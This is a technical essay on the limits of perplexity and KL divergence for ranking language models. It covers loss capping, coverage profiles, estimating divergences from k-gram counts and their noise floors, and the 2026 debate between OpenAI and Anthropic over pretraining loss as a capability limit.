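Here η is small and L is large. The divergence between the two models, in either direction, is ηL(1 − e⁻ᴸ). If a fair coin decides which model is the true source P, and we draw m test items from P, then with probability at least 1 − 2ηm every item is x₀, to which both models give the same probability. In that case the data contain no information about which model is correct, so any scoring method will pick the wrong one with probability at least ½(1 − 2ηm) overall.

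With η = 0.0001, L = 20,000 and 1,000 test documents, the wrong model's divergence from P is 2 nats per document and the right model's is zero, yet any method picks the wrong model at least 40% of the time. For a larger test set, one can keep the error rate this high by making η smaller and L larger. Aiyer and colleagues would accept a method whose chosen model is worse than the alternative by at most a constant factor plus a small error, but no method can guarantee even that here.

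The theorem is consistent with the confidence intervals of the previous section. Those intervals become accurate for a given pair of models as the test set grows, provided the differences in loss have finite variance. The theorem shows that no single test-set size is enough for every pair.

A rare failure can substantially change a language model's average loss per token only if its own loss per token is enormous. An extra loss of 20,000 nats on a 2,000-token document is 10 nats per token, which is conceivable for text in a script or file encoding the model has never seen. But if this happens in one document in 10,000, it adds an average of only 2 nats per document, or 0.001 nats per token.

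Rényi divergences are far more sensitive. For an order α greater than 1, the definition is

Rényi divergence = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ P(x)^α M(x)^(1−α)

and KL(P||M) is the limit as α falls to 1. The formula averages a power of the ratio P(x)/M(x), where KL averages only its logarithm. With L = 20 and η = e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, the KL divergence in the construction is 0.0009 nats. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is at least 10 nats. A test set of a few thousand documents would probably contain no sign of it.

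### When perplexity ranks models correctly

Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether perplexity could rank models by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions and never exceeds 1. In general, it can't. Suppose the data distribution P assigns probability 0.75 to a, 0.25 to b and 0 to c. Model 1 assigns 0.375 to a, 0.25 to b and 0.375 to c. Model 2 assigns only 0.25e⁻¹⁰ to b and the rest to a. Model 1 is farther from P in total variation distance (0.375 versus 0.25), but its KL divergence is lower (0.52 versus 2.28 nats), so it has the better perplexity even though over a third of its output never occurs in the data.

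Perplexity can rank two models reliably if at least one of them is already very close to the true distribution P. That model must give every sequence a probability between 1 − Δ and 1 + Δ times the true one, where Δ is at most of the order of ε² and ε is the error in total variation that the evaluator will accept. The evaluator can then use a number of test items proportional to (1/ε²) log(1/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of a wrong ranking.

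For an error of only 0.1, one model's probabilities must therefore be within about 1% of the truth. This is very strict for long texts because errors multiply. If a model's probability for each of 1,000 tokens is 0.1% too high, its probability for the whole text is 2.7 times the true value. The theorem thus justifies perplexity for small problems with an almost correct model, but gives little support for using it to rank text models by total variation.

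Perplexity is also unreliable for ranking models by a restricted KL divergence, which leaves out whichever small share of the data makes the divergence smallest. A model that is excellent on 95% of the data and gives the rest zero probability does very well by this measure, but its perplexity is infinite. Aiyer and colleagues know of no useful condition under which perplexity would rank models correctly by this restricted divergence, though measures built on bounded tests do better.

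### Capping the loss

A simple practical remedy is to prevent the model from giving any token a probability near zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, replace each next-token distribution by

M′(x | context) = 0.99 M(x | context) + 0.01/50,000

No token now has a probability below 0.0000002, so no token's loss exceeds ln 5,000,000 = 15.4 nats. Aiyer and colleagues mention a similar existing measure, ε-perplexity, which smooths perplexity for models that give some tokens zero probability.

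The cap limits how much a failure that the test set misses can add to the average loss, which would otherwise have no limit. If a type of document makes up at least 0.1% of the source, a test set of 3,000 independent documents has at least a 95% chance of containing one. A rarer type can add at most 0.0154 nats per token to the average, assuming its documents are of typical length.

The mixture M′ combines 99% of the model M with 1% of the uniform distribution over a 50,000-token vocabulary. Mixing raises a token's loss by at most −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats, and lowers it only if M gave the token a probability below 1/50,000. It also caps the loss at about 15.4 nats, even for a token whose loss under M was 30. But ranking models by M′ penalizes occasional extreme overconfidence less, which is a mistake where such overconfidence matters, as in compression. It helps to report the loss both with and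 without mixing. If the ranking changes, a small number of tokens decided it, and someone should read them.

Mixing is better than clipping the original losses at 15.4. M′ is still a probability distribution, so its loss is still a cross-entropy, and no model can have a lower expected loss than the true distribution. Clipped losses lack this guarantee, because a model can give very rare tokens zero probability for a fixed penalty and assign the saved probability to other tokens. For models with different tokenisers, the same mixture caps the loss at different values per byte.

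### Coverage

Limiting the penalty for rare failures is reasonable when the aim is a stable average. For some uses, though, what matters is how much of the data the model almost never produces. Reinforcement learning, for instance, rewards a model for good answers among those it has sampled, so it can't directly reinforce an answer that never comes up. Chen and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2025, the coverage profile, which Aiyer and colleagues define as

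C_N = probability, for x drawn from P, that P(x)/M(x) ≥ N

This is the share of real data that an exact sampler from M produces at least N times too rarely, so lower is better. For example, if the ratio is 100, an answer that turns up once in 10 draws from P turns up once in 1,000 draws from M.

Cross-entropy can miss large differences in coverage because it averages the logarithm of the ratio. Suppose that model A gives every real sequence 1/e of its true probability and spends the rest on sequences that P never produces. Its KL divergence is 1 nat, and at N = 100 its coverage profile is 0. Model B spreads nearly all its probability correctly over 90% of the data, but makes the other 10% about 22,000 times too rare. Its KL divergence is

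0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 × 10 = 0.905 nats

B has the better cross-entropy, but its coverage profile at N = 100 is 10%. For one real sequence in ten, drawing more samples from B is practically useless, whereas sampling from A takes only 2.7 times as many draws as sampling from P.

A low enough KL divergence does guarantee good coverage. The sequences that M makes too likely can lower KL(P||M) by at most 1/e nats in total, so the average of the positive log-ratios is at most KL(P||M) + 1/e. Markov's inequality then gives

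C_N ≤ (KL(P||M) + 1/e) / ln N

This bound is useful for short outputs, but the divergence is over whole sequences and grows with their length. An excess loss of 0.03 nats per token becomes 30 nats over a 1,000-token answer. The bound at N = 100 is then 6.6, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

Measuring coverage directly is also hard. Aiyer and colleagues show that finite data can't reliably rank models by the coverage profile, because the profile jumps when the ratio of true probability to model probability reaches N. Suppose N = 10 and a model gives some outcome a probability of 0.09. If the true probability is 0.9, the ratio is exactly 10 and the profile is 0.9. If the true probability is 0.8999, the ratio is just under 10 and the profile is 0, but no realistic test set could distinguish 0.8999 from 0.9.

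Ranking becomes possible if every outcome the source can produce has at least some minimum probability and no ratio is too close to N. But with a minimum of 1%, ratios at least 1 away from N = 10, and a 5% chance of error, the theorem's sufficient sample size is about 326,000. Real documents are so varied that each has a tiny probability, so the theorem isn't usable for them. When a program can check the answers, people usually draw N answers to each question and count how often at least one is correct, which is a related but easier measurement.

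### Held-out loss as a sign of capability

People use held-out loss to judge how capable a model is, as well as to compare predictions. The link between loss and capability is empirical. Du et al. (2024) found that a language model's pretraining loss predicted its performance on 12 datasets regardless of model size or training data size, and they checked this relation on the open models LLaMA and Pythia. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for all of those tasks.

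In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large amount of data. He proposes using perplexity to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. The published numbers are log-perplexities, which are average losses in nats per token, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. They were measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, using base models, which are models before reinforcement learning and other later training.

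overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70. If the tokens are the same throughout, going from 0.99 to 0.76 saves 332 bits per thousand tokens of code.

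It's harder to say how large an advance that is, because nobody knows the entropy of OpenAI's code. If it were 0.50 nats per token, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed 37% of GPT-4's avoidable loss; if it were 0.70, 71%. Equal drops in loss therefore needn't bring equal improvements in anything else, and the capability expected at a loss of 0.70 is a forecast from past models.

The evaluation group METR fitted two straight-line segments to these losses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the later rate and almost three years at the earlier one.

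The loss fell very unevenly over the earlier segment. It dropped by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would take more than three years at the segment's fitted rate. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-4.5, a larger model, did better. The change in 2026 therefore followed a long plateau.

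In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the steep later slope: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If gw is right, part of the slope is a one-off recovery, and extrapolating it would be a mistake. We can't distinguish this from a lasting acceleration using the loss data alone, because both would make the loss fall steeply over the first few months.

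*Don't Worry About the Vase* notes that OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, that the published losses may not correct for this, and that the held-out set is small. It also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts this. The 2024 tokeniser change could distort the comparison between GPT-4 and later models, but wouldn't by itself explain a change of slope in 2026.

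### The dispute over loss as a limit

OpenAI proposes that each lab adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached some milestone. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He publishes Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time, and calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

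oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, sets them out. Pretraining loss doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number through their choice of training mix and evaluation format. And a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The two companies' losses also aren't directly comparable, because each lab uses its own code, so Kaplan compares only the slopes.

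His evidence for the first drawback is a set of models with similar losses and very different scores on a capability index, AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost equal losses, but score 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

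These comparisons are consistent with loss being informative about pretraining. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the reasoning training of o1 and o3, and of those two, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. But the table shows that reasoning training matters at least as much as loss. This fits the definition of held-out loss, which is lower when a model better matches the distribution of existing code, including its mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for correct answers, whether or not anyone would have written them that way. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki accepts that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering, doesn't lower perplexity.

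Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss was on a plateau at the time, so anyone tracking only the loss would have missed it.

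In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November), Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when perplexity is held fixed, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear model that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity, adjusted for the tokeniser. The coefficient on the date, which gives the improvement at fixed perplexity, was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score was rising by 13.3 points a year, so the improvement at fixed perplexity was 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity might therefore at most halve the speed of progress.

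A model gains from training data that resemble the test. For that reason Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten benchmarks, rather than loss on one fixed set, to compare models trained on different years' datasets. More code in training could likewise make newer models look better on OpenAI's test. But Ivanov measured perplexity on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix, all newer than the models' training data, and the choice made little difference to the 52%. A focus on code is therefore unlikely to explain away the relation between loss and capability in general.

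The linear model explains 90% of the variation in ECI, but the models range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and size alone probably accounts for much of that. The release date is a proxy for everything outside pretraining loss, from reinforcement learning to compute per answer. Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to closed models, especially under a cap. The 52% comes from a period when labs were free to improve both pretraining and later training. If a cap blocked one of these, labs would probably put more money and researchers into the other, and capability at fixed perplexity could rise faster than it has so far.

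## How to estimate a divergence by counting short subsequences

We can compare the sampler's output G with real data by counting short runs of characters, which recur often enough for a sample of practical size to show how common they are. It would be more direct to generate many sequences and use the frequency of each whole sequence as its probability, but almost no sentence occurs twice. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, notes that such estimates vary too much to be useful except on very small datasets.

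### The procedure

1. Choose k and an alphabet. With 27 characters (the letters and the space) there are 27² = 729 possible pairs and 27³ = 19,683 possible triples. Call the number of possible k-grams K.
2. Count every run of k consecutive symbols in the test set and in the samples, after cleaning both in the same way. No run should cross from one document into the next. Call the count of k-gram i in the test set nᵢ and its count in the samples sᵢ, with totals N and S.
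3. Choose a direction: forward KL penalises missing k-grams, and reverse KL penalises spurious ones.
4. Smooth the table that goes in the denominator by adding a constant c to every count, then compute the sum.

For forward KL, the estimate is

Σ (nᵢ/N) ln [ (nᵢ/N) / ((sᵢ + c)/(S + Kc)) ]

Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, call this the augmented plug-in estimator. Reverse KL swaps the two sets.

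A larger k captures longer patterns. The true divergence can't fall as k grows, because summing a table of triples gives the table of pairs. But each extra character multiplies the number of cells by 27. Word fragments need even larger tables, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, so characters or bytes are usually the better alphabet.

### Zeros and the smoothing constant

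Suppose the test set is the sequence ABABBA, where one of the five adjacent pairs is BB, and the only sample is ABABABA, which has no BB. Without smoothing, the forward KL contains the term 0.2 ln(0.2/0), so it is infinite. The model may well be able to produce BB, and a longer sample might have contained it.

Infinite values are common with real text. *Divergent discourse between protests and counter-protests* (2016), a study of tweets, avoids KL because a single word found in only one of two texts makes it infinite. Chen (2008) notes in *Performance Prediction for Exponential Language Models* that n-gram models fitted without smoothing typically have infinite cross-entropy on test data.

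Smoothing makes the estimate finite, but the constant can determine the result. In a made-up example, four k-grams have test frequencies of 33%, 33%, 33% and 1%. In samples of a thousand k-grams from each model, their counts are 333, 333, 334 and 0 for model A, and 450, 300, 240 and 10 for model B.

| Constant c | Forward KL of A, nats | Forward KL of B, nats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.034 |
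| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.034 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.034 |

A ranks first with c = 1 but not with c = 0.01. Every tenfold cut in c adds about 0.01 × ln 10 = 0.023 nats to A's estimated divergence, where 0.01 is the share of the test data that is missing from A's samples. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should report c and show whether changing it changes the ranking.

There are other ways to fill the empty cells. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, replace each zero count with one and leave the other counts unchanged. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues (2021), in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models*, recommend smoothed estimators such as Krichevsky-Trofimov, which sets c to 1/2, and Good-Turing, which estimates the total probability of unseen outcomes from the number seen exactly once. For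 example, if 50 of 1,000 counts belong to k-grams that occurred once, the Good-Turing estimate is 5%. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) also adds a small constant to each count, because samples from long-tailed distributions miss many outcomes. But adding 1 to each count changes the table a lot when most cells are empty. With 10,000 counts and 19,683 cells, the added counts make up about two thirds of the smoothed total.

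In a k-gram comparison, the KL divergence can be infinite in either direction, because both tables are raw frequencies and each may lack a k-gram that the other contains. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) considers how far raw frequencies are from a true distribution. In that case, one unseen outcome makes the KL from the truth to the frequencies infinite, but the KL from the frequencies to the truth stays finite, since a sample never contains an outcome of zero probability.

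The tweet study uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead, which compares each distribution with their average A = (P + G)/2:

JSD = ½ KL(P||A) + ½ KL(G||A)

Every k-gram that occurs in either set has a positive frequency in A, so this divergence is finite without smoothing and never exceeds ln 2 nats (1 bit). However, *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives an upward bias from sampling noise, which grows with the vocabulary and shrinks with the amount of text.

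### The noise floor

Two finite sets from the same source almost never have identical k-gram frequencies, so their estimated divergence is above zero. To find its expected size, let k-gram i have true probability pᵢ and let aᵢ and bᵢ be its observed frequencies in the two sets. When both frequencies are close to pᵢ, expanding the logarithm to second order gives

KL ≈ ½ Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / pᵢ

If the counts are independent draws, aᵢ − bᵢ has mean zero and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/N + 1/S). Averaging over possible datasets, the pᵢ in the denominator cancels:

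noise floor ≈ ½ (1/N + 1/S) Σ (1 − pᵢ) = ((K − 1)/2) × (1/N + 1/S)

K is strictly the number of k-grams the source can produce, which for English is fewer than the full table holds. *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information* (Paninski, 2003) gives the one-sided version. With N observations, the expected KL divergence of the observed frequencies from the true ones is about (K − 1)/(2N) and never exceeds ln(1 + (K − 1)/N).

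With N = S, the floor is (K − 1)/N, the number of free parameters in the table divided by the amount of data. Chen cites the same ratio from Akaike's work as the expected gap between a fitted model's loss on new data and its loss on its training data. The ratios match because forward KL is the test-set loss of a table fitted to the samples minus that of a table fitted to the test set, and the second table is scored on the data it was fitted to.

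The formula needs several counts in most cells. For trigrams with 10,000 counts on each side, the average cell has about half a count and the formula fails. We can still compute the floor in one case, when c = 1 and N = S. If a count n follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the average of n ln n equals λ times the average of ln(n + 1). The logarithms from the two sets then cancel for any source, and the expected forward KL is ln(1 + K/N). K is the number of cells in the full table, because smoothing gives every cell some probability.

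| k | Cells | Formula at 10,000 counts a side, nats | Floor with c = 1, nats | Counts a side for a floor of 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 729 | 0.073 | 0.070 | 73,000 |
| 3 | 19,683 | 1.97 (invalid) | 1.09 | 2.0 million |
| 4 | 531,441 | 53 (invalid) | 3.99 | 53 million |

A perfect model would therefore score about 1.09 nats on trigrams at this size. A smaller constant raises this score. With c = 0.01 and a source in which all trigrams are equally common, a perfect model would score 3.03 nats.

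A divergence between word distributions is even harder to estimate, because a longer text keeps introducing new words. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the r-th most common word is proportional to r^−γ, with γ a little above 1 for English. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015) show in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails* that the floor of the Jensen-Shannon divergence then falls only as N^−(1 − 1/γ). If γ is 1.25, ten times as much text lowers the floor by just 37%. In their simulations, three alternatives to raw frequencies, including one with a standard bias correction, showed the same slow decline. They recommend a variant of the divergence based on squared frequencies, which for two distributions p and q reduces to ¼ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)². The floor of this variant falls as 1/N, but rare words hardly affect its value.

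### Overlapping windows and repeated text

Consecutive k-grams share k − 1 symbols, so they are not independent draws. In a single sequence of As and Bs, for example, the counts of AB and BA cannot differ by more than one. If the symbols are independent, this overlap leaves the average floor unchanged but makes individual estimates more variable. A standard chi-square test on the counts would therefore use the wrong threshold.

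Repetition in real text also raises the floor. An article about Zimbabwe repeats "Zim" far more often than independent draws from English would, which increases the variance of the counts. In the extreme case where both sets contain every sentence five times, 10,000 counts carry only as much information as 2,000, and the formula gives a bigram floor of 0.36 nats instead of 0.073. We usually can't calculate the size of this effect, so we have to measure the floor.

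### How much data any estimator needs

A better estimator does not remove the need for data. Bu and colleagues prove that, without a limit on the ratio between the two distributions, no estimator of KL has a bounded worst-case error, even with only two possible outcomes. In their example, P gives each outcome probability 1/2, and two candidates for G give the first outcome probabilities e⁻ˢ and 1/(2s). With s = 100,000, a thousand samples from either candidate would almost certainly contain only the second outcome, yet the forward KL is about 50,000 nats for the first candidate and 5.4 for the second.

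Suppose instead that no k-gram is more than f times as common in the data as in the sampler's output. Bu and colleagues show that the plug-in estimator with add-constant smoothing is then reliable, even in the worst case, if N is much larger than K and S is much larger than fK. If the sampler produces some trigrams only a tenth as often as they occur in the data, S should be far above 200,000. The best possible estimators reduce both requirements by a factor of about log K. Han and colleagues express this gain by saying that their estimator does about as well with n samples as the simple one does with n ln n.

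Both groups achieve this by treating rare and common k-grams differently. Counts allow an unbiased estimate of a polynomial in the probabilities but not of a logarithm, so for rare k-grams both groups replace the logarithm with a polynomial that approximates it. For common k-grams, they use the observed frequencies with a small correction. In Bu and colleagues' simulations, which had 10,000 cells and included Zipf distributions, the two groups' estimators had lower errors than three simpler ones. The theorems leave out constant factors, so they can't be used to show that a particular sample is large enough.

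Paninski studied the related problem of estimating entropy, where bias is also a much bigger problem than scatter. By his rule of thumb for the worst case, bias dominates until N reaches about K²/(ln K)², which is 12,000 counts for the bigrams here and 4 million for the trigrams. For example, ten draws from 500 equally likely cells can never give an entropy estimate above log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, though the true entropy is 8.97 bits. Repeated estimates cluster tightly around a wrong value, so ordinary confidence intervals are much too narrow.

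### Measuring and lowering the floor

The most dependable check compares real data with real data. It splits the real documents at random into two groups, treats one as model output, and runs the same code with the same k, c, N and S. Repeating this with other splits gives a range of divergences. If that range is 0.07 to 0.09 nats and the model's divergence is 0.08, the test has found no difference, which is weak evidence that the model is good. Unlike the formula, this baseline includes the effects of repetition, overlap and smoothing.

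The baseline needs enough real data to serve as both the samples and the test set. If this means splitting the test set in half, the model's comparison should also use half-sized sets. Subtracting the baseline from the model's score gives only a rough estimate of the divergence, because a model that uses fewer distinct k-grams than real text has a different amount of sampling noise.

*Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022) uses shuffling for a similar purpose. It measures the KL divergence between the distribution of words near a given word and the distribution of words in the whole corpus. This divergence is larger for rare words, but much of the difference is sampling error. Shuffling the corpus removes any real association between words while keeping their counts, so the divergence that remains measures this error.

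Another remedy is to draw many more samples than there are test sequences. With 10,000 test bigrams and 100,000 sampled ones, the floor falls from 0.073 to 0.040 nats, and with unlimited samples it would be 0.036. In forward KL, the remaining floor comes from the entropy of the test table, which is the same for every model, so it cancels when two models are compared on the same test set. Extra samples also fill empty cells in the denominator, except those for k-grams that the sampler's truncation rules out. Reverse KL benefits less because its denominator is the test table, and more samples will include more rare k-grams that the test set lacks.

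One can also subtract an estimate of the bias. The Miller-Madow correction, applied to both sets, subtracts the formula above with K replaced by the number of k-grams observed. This works when the floor is already small. Paninski shows that in badly undersampled data, the Miller-Madow correction removes only about half a nat from the bias of an entropy estimate. He also shows that the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate leaving out one observation at a time, removes about one nat. With 10,000 draws from a million equally likely cells, the bias is about 4.6 nats, so neither method removes much of it.

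Using fewer cells is often more effective. Merging all rare k-grams into one "other" cell lowers K, and using a separate dataset to choose which ones to merge avoids favouring either set. However, merging hides any differences among the merged k-grams. Liu and colleagues analyse this trade-off for a bounded divergence and find that, with a well-chosen partition, the number of cells should grow only as the cube root of the sample size. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 22 cells for 10,000 samples.

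A permutation test checks whether a difference could be noise. It pools the real and generated sequences, reassigns the labels "real" and "generated" at random, and recomputes the divergence. After 999 permutations, the p-value is (1 + n)/1,000, where n is the number of permuted divergences at least as large as the original. The labels must be shuffled across whole sequences, because shuffling them across individual k-grams would treat repetition within a document as independent evidence. The test only checks whether the two distributions are identical, so with enough data it will reject any imperfect model, however slight its faults.

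A bootstrap over whole sequences can give an interval for the difference in divergence between two models. Each resample omits about 37% of the sequences and repeats others, which adds to the sampling noise already present. For bigrams at 10,000 counts, the resampled divergences would centre roughly 0.07 nats above the original estimate, so an interval that takes the middle 95% of resampled values for one model can be badly off. An interval for the difference is safer because much of the shift cancels.

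### Comparing fitted models

A variant of k-gram counting fits the same kind of simple model to each set and compares the fits. Let F_P be the model fitted to the real sequences and F_G the one fitted to the samples. The forward estimate is the average over real sequences of

ln F_P(x) − ln F_G(x)

and the reverse estimate is the average over samples of the same expression with the models swapped.

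immuneML, a software platform for machine learning on immune-receptor sequences, has an evaluator of this kind. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Adaptive Immune Receptors with immuneML* describes a release that also benchmarks generative models on the specificity and novelty of their sequences. By default, the KL evaluator compares triples of amino acids in CDR3, the most variable region of the receptor. It reports both directions and lists the sequences that contribute most to each. A biologist can therefore see which triples the generator gets wrong, which a single KL value would hide.

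The fitted model in immuneML multiplies the probabilities of all the overlapping triples in a sequence and then multiplies by a probability for the length. Apart from smoothing, the result is

(average triples per sequence) × (KL between triple tables) + (KL between lengths)

A CDR3 of 15 amino acids has 13 triples, so a KL of 0.05 nats per triple becomes 0.65 nats per sequence before the length term. Longer receptors have more triples, so their results aren't directly comparable with those for shorter ones. Multiplying by the number of triples also raises the noise floor. With 100,000 sequences of this length in each set and all 8,000 possible triples in use, the floor is about 0.08 nats per sequence, or more if sequences share long stretches.

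The smoothing is light because a single added count is spread over all the triples, so each gets 1/8,000 of a count. If a triple occurs once in the real data and never in an equally large generated set, it adds 9 nats to the value for the real sequence that contains it. One such sequence in every hundred would add 0.09 nats to the average.

The evaluator also scores F_P on the sequences it was fitted to, which gives F_P the unfair advantage described earlier. A simple fix is to fit both models on equal amounts of data and average the difference over real sequences that neither model has seen. If the samples and the real data come from the same source, F_P and F_G are then interchangeable, so the expected result is exactly zero at any sample size, although individual results can be negative. The standard immuneML report also uses the generator's own training set as the real sequences, so a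 generator that copied them would do very well. Held-out receptors would be a better reference.

The choice of fitted model decides which differences can count. On new real data, the expected result is

KL(P||F_G) − KL(P||F_P)

so a difference between P and G that leaves the two fits the same contributes nothing. immuneML's triple model ignores position. If a generator put a motif from the start of the receptor at the end, with almost the same triples overall, the triple model would barely register the change. A position weight matrix, which gives each position its own amino-acid frequencies, would register it strongly, but would miss a generator that got every position right on average and paired the wrong amino acids.

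Treating overlapping triples as independent also counts some differences more than once, since one changed amino acid can alter three triples. A Markov chain that predicts each amino acid from the previous two uses the same counts without this repetition. For long sequences, its divergence per amino acid is the KL between triples minus the KL between pairs. If those are 0.05 and 0.03 nats, the chain gives 0.02 nats per amino acid, or 0.26 nats over 13 predictions, compared with 0.65 from the triple model. immuneML includes code for a simpler chain that predicts each amino acid from the one before it and also models where sequences begin and end. A neural network could capture longer patterns, but it would need more data, and the difference between two fitted networks would depend on training as well as on the sequences.

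## Why matching short subsequences does not show that a model is good

With unlimited test data and samples, the noise floor would be zero, and we would know the k-gram frequencies of the source P and of the sampler's output G exactly. Comparing these frequencies could still miss nearly everything wrong with a model, because very different distributions over sequences can have identical frequencies of short subsequences.

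### The k-gram divergence is only a lower bound

Let g be the k symbols that start at some fixed position in a sequence, and let r be the rest of the sequence. Since P(x) = P(g) P(r|g), and likewise for G, the divergence splits into two terms:

KL(P||G) = KL(P(g)||G(g)) + average over g from P of KL(P(r|g)||G(r|g))

The last term is never negative, so the KL over k-grams at a fixed position never exceeds the KL over whole sequences. The same holds for reverse KL, with P and G exchanged. A large k-gram divergence proves that the sampler's output is at least that far from the data, but a small one proves very little because the last term can be any size.

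People usually pool the k-grams from all positions. If all sequences have the same length, the inequality still holds, because pooling averages the tables for P and G with the same weights, and the KL between two averages is at most the average KL. If the lengths vary, it can fail. Suppose P produces the single symbol "a" 99% of the time and a run of 99 "b"s 1% of the time, while G produces the run only 0.1% of the time and "a" otherwise. The KL over whole sequences is 0.020 bits. But "b" makes up half of the symbols from P and only 9% of those from G, so the KL over pooled single symbols is 0.80 bits. A pooled value above zero still means that G differs from P, but it may overstate the difference.

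### A rule that no pair of symbols reveals

Suppose a source writes bits in blocks of three. The first two bits are fair coin tosses, and the third is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. The only possible blocks are 000, 011, 101 and 110, each with probability 1/4. We can compare this source with a model that tosses a fair coin for every bit.

Any two bits from the source are independent and fair, whether they come from the same block or from different ones. The coin-tossing model therefore matches all single-bit and pair frequencies, and its bigram KL is zero. Yet it gives each block the source can produce a probability of 1/8 instead of 1/4, so its log-loss is 1 bit per block higher than that of the true distribution. Half of the blocks it generates could never come from the source.

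Trigrams reveal the difference, but only faintly if we count them with a sliding window. Two thirds of the windows straddle two blocks, and in those windows all eight triples are equally likely. Overall, each permitted triple has a frequency of 1/6 and each forbidden one 1/12, compared with 1/8 for coin tosses. The KL is

4 × (1/6) log₂(8/6) + 4 × (1/12) log₂(8/12) = 0.082 bits

Longer blocks make the difference much harder to find. If the tenth bit in a block of ten is the exclusive-or of the previous nine, coin tosses match the source at every order up to nine. At order ten, only one window in ten lines up with a block, and the KL is 0.0072 bits. With 10,000 counts on each side, the noise floor is about 0.15 bits, 20 times the KL. Lowering the floor to the size of the KL would take about 200,000 counts on each side.

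Held-out likelihood distinguishes the two models with little test data. A model that captures the rule gives every block twice the probability that the coin-toss model does, so after ten blocks, or 100 bits, its likelihood is 1,024 times as high. The evaluator doesn't need to know that there is a rule or how long the blocks are.

Text rarely has exact parity constraints, but checksums work the same way. The last digit of a payment card number depends on all the others, yet a model that generated it at random would still match the frequencies of short runs of digits. Code and mathematical arguments also have constraints that involve many symbols at once, though these usually affect the frequencies of short subsequences to some extent.

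### Pairs of symbols far apart

One response is to still count pairs, but of symbols that are further apart. The mutual information between symbols d positions apart is the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their separate distributions. It measures how many bits of information one symbol gives about the other.

Lin and Tegmark (2016) proved in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* that the mutual information between two symbols falls exponentially with the distance between them in a Markov chain, where each symbol depends only on the one before. The theorem excludes chains that can get stuck in one part of their range or that cycle forever. The starting symbol's influence on the probabilities after d steps is proportional to λᵈ, where λ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the chain's transition matrix, in absolute value. When this influence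 is small, mutual information is proportional to its square, λ²ᵈ. If λ is 0.8, increasing the distance from 10 to 100 symbols cuts the mutual information by a factor of about 10¹⁷. In English and French text, music by Bach and the human genome, mutual information falls roughly as a power law, so it is still measurable at distances where a practical Markov model has almost none.

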